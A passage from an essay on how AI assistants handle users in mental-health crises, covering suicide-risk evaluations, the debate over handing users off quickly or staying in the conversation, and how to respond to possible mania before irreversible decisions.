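Every message in the study added a risk factor, so risk was always highest at the seventh message. OLMo might invite less talk by the seventh message of any conversation, and the study included no harmless chats of the same length to show whether it does. Judd and colleagues point out that they tested one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders, and that clinicians' ratings can't show how a suicidal person would react. OLMo is also roughly comparable to GPT-4o mini, and much less capable than the assistants most people use now.

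An earlier study, Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* (2025), used the same five-part checklist to score how six better-known models answered 180 prompts about suicide, violence, abuse and psychosis. The checklist covers whether a reply names the risk, shows empathy, encourages the user to seek help, gives a specific resource and invites them to keep talking. Claude came first with an average of 0.88 out of 1. Only Claude and Grok 3 regularly invited users to keep talking (0.83 each), and the other four rarely or never did. Grok never gave a specific resource, so the users it invited to keep talking weren't told where else to go. ChatGPT ranked near the bottom despite a perfect score for empathy.

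All six models are now out of date, so the results are mainly useful as history. They do show that a model can invite someone to talk without telling them where to get help, or the other way round.

### Hand over quickly, or stay?

Sentio acknowledges that nobody knows whether an AI should invite a person in crisis to keep talking. Talking might help them feel supported until they reach a human. Firmly ending the conversation and clearly telling them to contact someone might be more responsible for a system that can't keep them safe. Sentio's checklist still gives a point for the invitation, so an assistant that referred the person to human help perfectly but didn't invite them to continue would lose a fifth of the marks.

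Common Sense Media favours a quick handover, at least for teenagers. It criticises Claude for asking follow-up questions in most exchanges, arguing that the goal in a sensitive mental health conversation should be "rapid handoff to real-world care". It also praises Claude for telling a tester that it would not keep engaging after the tester had described serious psychosis and refused to get help. That reply would have violated OpenAI's October 2025 rule.

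The case for a quick handover is that an assistant can't sit with the user or see whether he has been drinking. A conversation that feels like help may also replace the phone call he would otherwise have made. Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes something like this happened to her daughter. Follow-up questions deserve suspicion too, because they suit a company that wants people to spend longer in its app.

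But ending a conversation doesn't connect the user to a person. Judging by the accounts that Ajmani and colleagues collected, few users seem to contact a helpline afterwards, so for many the alternative to the assistant may be nobody. If nearly half of suicide attempts follow within ten minutes of the first thought, keeping someone occupied for half an hour could matter a great deal. That is an inference from patients' memories of their attempts, and no trial has compared assistants that keep talking with assistants that stop.

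I expect that staying in the conversation would do better in such a trial for adults, if the conversation has a purpose. A good crisis counsellor stays on the line while the caller finds his sister's number. An assistant can do much the same by asking whether he is alone, what is within reach and who could come over. Asking him to say more about his theory of the universe only keeps him in the app. The software can also make the handover part of the conversation. Claude already lets users call or text 988 from inside the app, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Platformer in 2025 that a button might work better than making people switch to the phone.

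### Can one assistant judge its role?

Common Sense Media's deeper objection is that a general assistant can't reliably tell when to give information, when to listen sympathetically and when to send someone elsewhere. A friend, a doctor or a school counsellor knows who they are talking to and what their own job is, but Claude can't be certain of either. The reviewers found it sometimes too direct and sometimes too generic, and concluded that teenagers should not use it for emotional support at all. In October 2026 the organisation also called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

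The obvious reply is that adults may decide for themselves whom to confide in. The Model Spec of October 2025 aimed to give users as much autonomy as was safe and feasible. Many adults know that ChatGPT isn't a therapist and still prefer to talk to it at three in the morning. Friends and family doctors also misjudge their role, and no one suggests that people should stop talking to them for that reason.

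I think this reply is a good argument against a general ban, but not against limits on particular requests. An adult's right to talk about wanting to die doesn't oblige the assistant, or a friend, to help him die. Autonomy also assumes that a person's choices are his own, and a crisis can undermine that for a few hours. Both companies treat teenagers differently. According to OpenAI's release notes, its model should refuse to help users under 18 conceal harm and should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk.

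Common Sense Media is probably right that no assistant gets its role right every time, which is another reason to prefer responses that do little harm when they are mistaken.

### Resigning at four in the morning

Mania is a different case because the user feels wonderful and the danger is in the task. In an example from the Model Spec of October 2025, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flights to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply mentions the lack of sleep and the sudden decision, encourages rest, and suggests talking to a professional or someone he trusts, without looking for flights. The bad reply celebrates his energy and lists flights.

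That case is easy because every sign points to the same conclusion. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 Spec are too easy in the same way, and so teach a model little about hard cases. In the approved reply, the assistant also never tells the user that it has decided not to search, so the user has to work that out.

A harder case is a woman who writes at four in the morning that she has barely slept since Sunday and has never thought so clearly. She wants a resignation letter to send before work and a plan for investing her $40,000 savings in one small company. She could be manic, or she could be nervous and overexcited about something she has planned for a year.

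A few questions would help tell the two apart. People with insomnia are usually exhausted, while people with mania often sleep very little and don't feel tired, so the assistant can ask how she feels after four nights of little sleep. It can also ask whether she had this plan a month ago, whether anyone close to her has seemed worried, and whether she has felt like this before. Her answers wouldn't be enough for a diagnosis, and the assistant shouldn't offer one.

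An assistant needs very little evidence of mania to justify suggesting that she wait two days. Suppose the delay costs her $100 in irritation and missed gains if she is well. If she is manic, suppose the investment would lose her $20,000 and the suggestion has a one in ten chance of stopping her, so it saves her $2,000 on average. The suggestion is then worth making if the chance that she is manic is above 100 ÷ (2,000 + 100), or just under 5%. Refusing all help is harder to justify, because it does more harm to a well person and may achieve little with an ill one, who can write two lines to her manager herself.

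The assistant should tell her openly that it won't help her send the letter or move the money tonight, because those steps are irreversible, and keep helping with the rest. It could draft a request for a few days' leave, which would give her time while she keeps her job. It could also go through what she would live on after resigning, and explain what happens to people who put everything into one company. Under OpenAI's rules, the model was already supposed to give financial information without definitive advice, and the example answer about buying a single stock includes the point that broad index funds suit most people better. If she comes back two days later, rested and with the same plan, the assistant should help her resign.

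This matters more now that assistants can act. An assistant with access to her email and brokerage account could do both things before she had second thoughts. OpenAI's Spec has told models since September 2025 to minimise irreversible actions, but Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 version lowers this to a principle that users can explicitly override. Most people should be able to override it, but a woman in a manic episode would do so without hesitating.

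She could decide this better while she was well. Some people with bipolar disorder already write instructions for relatives and doctors to follow in their next episode. An assistant could store similar instructions, such as to hold any large payment for 48 hours and to suggest calling her sister if she mentions not sleeping. Claude's users can edit or delete what it remembers about them at any time, which normally protects their privacy. But these instructions would need an exception she had agreed to in advance, such as a two-day wait before a deletion takes effect.
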